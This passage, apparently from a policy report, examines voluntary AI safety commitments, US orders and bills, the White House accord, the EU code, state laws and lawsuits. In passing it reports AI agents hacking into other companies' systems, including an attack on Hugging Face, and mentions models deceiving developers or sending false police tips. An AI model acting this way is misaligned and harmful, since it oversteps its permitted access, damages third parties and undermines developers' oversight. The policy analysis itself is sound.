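But legislators also need to know whether a practice works. Even Israel's disappointing agreement on air pollution gave the government an inventory of emissions. The AI commitments have produced many policies and some safety reports, but no comparable record of which tests found dangerous abilities, which safeguards failed and how often companies overruled their own safety staff. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did and what they changed because of it.

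Wildeford also doubts that the slow learning that worked in aviation will work for AI. Airlines had decades to develop their standards, while AI models can improve greatly within two or three years. Some AI failures might also be too severe to learn from afterwards. If so, governments may need to act before a trial has given clear results, even at the risk of getting some rules wrong.

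## The threat of law behind AI commitments

By December 2026, more than three years after the first commitments to the White House, the US Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI. Presidents had issued and repealed orders, and senators had drafted bills that stalled. Stronger legal pressure on AI developers came from the European Union and a few American states.

### Presidential orders

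In October 2023, three months after the first seven companies made their commitments, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies training the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results and describe how they protected the model weights. The order gave officials no power to stop a release, but companies could see it as a first step towards stricter rules.

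President Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI within hours of returning to office in January 2025. His administration's AI policy plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The administration evidently saw the order as a threat of future regulation and wanted to remove that threat.

Policy began to change in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. By May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump cancelled the signing of an AI order that month because he feared it would make the United States lose its lead over China, but he signed one in June. O'Brien (2026), in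 *Trump killed his own AI order*, reports that the June order lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees.

Some critics doubt that developers can refuse the review in practice. The article *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* calls it a "de facto mandatory" licence, because refusing would be against a company's interests. In August the White House met leading developers and settled on a framework for the reviews, but kept the text private. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has set up the equivalent of a licensing system without authority from Congress. The White House denies that it oversees all new models.

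If these critics are right, companies face a real sanction without a law. But it would differ from the threats in the economic models, where a firm knows what it must do to avoid a law. Under a secret framework, a president could delay a company's model for reasons unrelated to safety. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that officials could "weaponize" the policy against companies they were in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Companies would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the president, which might not make their models any safer.

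### Bills that stalled in Congress

In summer 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives circulated a draft Great American AI Act, which the law firm Haug Partners describes as a federal framework for AI development. The Senate became more active in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 10 September senators from both parties appeared as if they might introduce a safety bill within a week, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026).

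The Senate draft would have been a substantial threat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it included a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) and gave the government power to block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

The momentum didn't last, though Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress and a president who still opposed regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold judged that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Another proposal would have had the Federal Trade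 Commission, the national consumer protection and competition agency, enforce disclosure rules for some AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that day. Two days later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

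So the companies signed just as a federal law was becoming less likely. In the bargaining models, a firm gives up little to avoid a law it doesn't expect, and a government that dislikes the law has trouble threatening to pass it. But the companies may have been trying to head off a later campaign for a law. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a modest early step can stop such a campaign before it starts, and public alarm over the hacking gave the companies a reason to take one.

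### The White House accord

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was the chief architect of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for all AI. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the idea came from his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. Administration officials helped shape the text, but it was closer to an industry pledge than to terms a government had negotiated.

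Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The terms fit on one page and ask companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
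2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The promise of an external auditor improves on the earlier commitments, which left outside checking largely to the companies. But each company designs the controls, and the auditor reports to that company's board. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings, send them to the government or withdraw a model that fails. Germany's agreement on scrapped cars showed that independent experts can achieve little without proper supervision.

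The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. It says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but gives no date and doesn't say what would prompt this. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The accord's supporters disagree about how much it accomplishes. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called it a start. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished. If legislators take Sacks's view, the accord could weaken the case for a law before anyone knows whether the companies have kept their commitments.

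### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December 2026 the six companies met the White House's AI task force and agreed to the first deadlines. The government's statement listed SpaceX in place of xAI, which it had acquired. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates:

| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
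| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic company standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask a company for the name of its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must announce a timeline for the technical controls in December, but the government hasn't set a final date for the controls themselves. Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to establish common standards, again with no date. And the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will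 aim" to hold the January board meetings.

The task force could still revive the threat of a law. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work, until about mid-February 2027. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it has commissioned a report on AI risks that will cover the control of models and accountability for them.

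The first deadlines will therefore pass shortly before the task force's time runs out. The task force could easily check whether companies have met them and recommend a law if they haven't, but the administration hasn't said that it will. Trump has mentioned one other possibility, a 10-person board to police AI safety (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*).

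### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but the duties it covers are compulsory. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. The code, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they are obeying the Act, while those that refuse must show this in some other way and can expect more questions from the European Commission.

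Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Refusing didn't free Meta from its legal duties, so it had much less to gain by staying out than a firm that can avoid a law through its competitors' efforts.

The safety chapter requires companies to file a first report within two days if a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Companies must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

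The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk and take a model off the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

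This arrangement resembles the Dutch covenants, in which a company without an acceptable plan got an ordinary permit. In both cases the law already exists, so the government can carry out its threat without new legislation. But companies that sign the code still define many of their own risk thresholds, and Britain's climate agreements showed that a clear penalty achieves little when targets are easy to meet. The enforcement powers are only four months old, so it is too early to tell whether the code has made models safer.

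### State laws with deadlines and fines

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's took effect in January 2026. The other two start in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which also gives the New York terms in this comparison:

| | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | None |
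| EU code and AI Act | 2 to 15 days | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours | No compulsory audit | $1 million for a first violation |

California and New York apply their main requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework. California can also fine a company for failing to follow its framework, which makes promises the company wrote itself legally binding, unlike the commitments made at Seoul.

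The drawback is that a company can avoid a fine by promising less. It can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement should at least make it harder to drop a promise quietly, but several developers have already weakened promises in public.

California's reporting rule is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent sending the police a false tip would probably not count. New York's shorter deadline applies only to incidents its law covers.

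The fines are small for the largest developers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined at most $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. If skipping a safety test let such a company release a profitable model a month earlier, a $1 million fine alone would not stop it. Damage to its reputation, or lawsuits that use the violation as evidence, might matter more.

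An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, two months before the White House accord. The accord's signers may therefore have promised to hire auditors that most of them would soon have needed anyway. If they keep their promise, the accord's main additional effect could be to bring the first audits forward by about a year.

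### Attempts to override the states

The administration has tried several times to limit state AI laws. Its 2025 plan proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome rules. Republicans in Congress wanted to go further and stop states from enforcing AI laws for up to ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal.

In December 2025 Trump ordered two of his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, which the White House published in March 2026. A speaker on Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described it as "very broad preemption of state AI laws" with very little federal policy. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues also found it short on details in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It is still a proposal (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). A president can't cancel a state law by order,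 so the state laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

A single national law might still be better than three or more different state laws. Companies would have one set of rules, and residents of states without an AI law would get the same protection as Californians. The Senate draft of September 2026 would have replaced state laws with a federal power to block dangerous models. But a federal law that overrode state laws and put little in their place would remove the strongest legal pressure developers face in the United States. Even the prospect of such a law might encourage companies to delay preparing for the state laws.

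### Broken promises and lawsuits

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also break an existing law. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids businesses to deceive consumers, and the commission has long used it against companies that ignore their own privacy policies. In 2012 the commission reached a settlement with Facebook over broken privacy promises. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission accused it of violating that settlement.

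AI safety promises are harder to enforce this way. The commission must show that a statement would mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. "We test every model with independent experts before release" might qualify, but a promise to "work toward" sharing information probably wouldn't. The first time a company deceives consumers, it also usually gets an order to stop, and a fine only if it violates that order.

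The commission may not want to bring such a case either. Under the 2025 AI plan, it is to review earlier investigations to check whether they burden AI innovation too heavily. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the Federal Trade Commission, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

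States and private plaintiffs can sue AI developers without waiting for the federal government to act. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Duball reports an earlier class action over the same attack, in which the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying that its agents acted on their own.

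Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to be careful even if it has signed no commitment, and it doesn't depend on a majority in Congress. But courts are slow, and a victim has to show that the company's conduct caused the harm. Liability also does little to deter companies from risking a catastrophe too large for any of them to pay for.

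### Governments as customers

Governments could reward safer companies by buying from them. For example, a defence ministry might require an independent audit before it buys a model. Developers would then have to keep their promises to win contracts, much as British companies had to accept energy targets to get a tax discount.

In the best-known American case, the government opposed a developer's restrictions rather than pushing for them. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude, the company's AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation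 Upheld* (2026).

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the appeals court's majority accepted this. A military has good reason not to depend on a supplier that could restrict a system in wartime. But other developers could see that a company had lost government business after insisting on limits to how its models are used. The government's buying power can support voluntary commitments only if the government wants companies to keep them.

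### Companies outside the agreements

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch on 29 September but didn't sign the accord. Both sell AI models and run much of the computing that other developers rely on. If the accord delays a federal law, they can benefit without having to hire an auditor. They still have other obligations, since both made the 2023 and Seoul commitments and signed the European code.

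In November, another group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk.

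Companies can therefore choose the agreements that suit them. Meta signed the American accord but turned down the European code, and Microsoft did the reverse. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, as well as the Paris Call. No voluntary agreement covers every leading developer, and no government has promised to act if too few join.

Chinese developers are less exposed to American pressure. None signed the accord, and anyone can download and run their best models. An American company that delays a release for safety reasons might lose customers to a rival that didn't wait, and the public would gain less from the delay. When Trump cancelled the May order, he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody".

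A law can reach some foreign companies that an American accord can't. The European Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Enforcing it is harder when people can download the model, because a regulator can fine the company and remove the model from shops and websites but can't recall every downloaded copy. Competition from China is a better argument against long delays than against every safety duty, since reporting an incident within 72 hours would take a leading developer very little time or money.

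### When agreeing on restraint may be illegal

Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Supporting the same policy in public is much weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a secret plan to delay products, but even a weak lawsuit can make lawyers cautious.

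American courts don't automatically accept safety as an excuse for agreements among competitors. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers said price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Courts have good reason to be suspicious, since in 1969 the Justice Department accused carmakers of using an agreement on pollution controls to slow the technology down, and the companies settled.

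The government can also use antitrust law against agreements it dislikes. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department investigated them for possible antitrust violations and dropped the case a few months later.

An agreement to stop training larger models for six months would be much riskier than an agreement on how to test for dangerous abilities, because it would limit what companies could sell. Companies that agree on testing can still compete on price and quality. The accord stays close to this safer kind of cooperation, which may be one reason it contains no promise to pause.

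Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies judge what the government will tolerate, though it wouldn't prevent customers from suing. A law requiring every developer to take the same precautions would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because companies wouldn't have to make an agreement with each other.

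### Companies that help write the law

AI developers can influence whether a law passes and what it contains. OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law in June 2026, the same week that Altman met leaders of Congress. The proposal would turn recent and pending state laws into national rules, as Khan explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic later said the wording of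 that provision was "not precise enough".

Both companies supported some regulation. OpenAI's plan built on state laws, and Anthropic's bill gave the government a new power over models. Developers also know things about their models that legislators need to know. But a company that expects a law has good reason to support a mild one, especially if it would replace stricter state laws.

In Glachant's model, lobbying weakens the law that a firm faces, which can make a voluntary agreement look good by comparison. The accord may be an example. It may well be better than any law Congress would have passed in September 2026, but if companies' lobbying helped make Congress so unlikely to act, the comparison is weak evidence for voluntary commitments.

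### The argument over self-policing

The administration has several reasons for leaving companies to police themselves. Trump argues that outsiders would have trouble inspecting such complex models, and that law enforcement can deal with people who misuse them. The White House said in June that oversight of every new model would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Johnson said that new technology had already made a House AI task force's proposals obsolete.

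The speed of change is the most persuasive of these reasons. A law that required a particular test could force companies to keep running it long after unsafe models could pass it. This is a reason to let an agency update the tests, but it doesn't apply to a reporting deadline, which would still make sense for models far beyond today's. And if only companies understand their models, the government needs more information from them to tell whether self-policing works.

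Critics reply that companies don't suffer all the harm their mistakes cause. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking into other systems. If that report is right, some OpenAI staff had noticed the danger but couldn't make the company act on it. The accord's internal teams could face the same problem unless the new board committees are willing to overrule executives.

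Supporters of limited government also have concerns. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londoño calls the accord in many ways a positive step but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. His earlier warning about officials' discretion overlaps with the Center for American Progress's complaint about secret licensing, although his organisation and the Center usually disagree about regulation. A published law with fixed duties would address much of that concern, because companies could read what the government expected of them and challenge its decisions in court.
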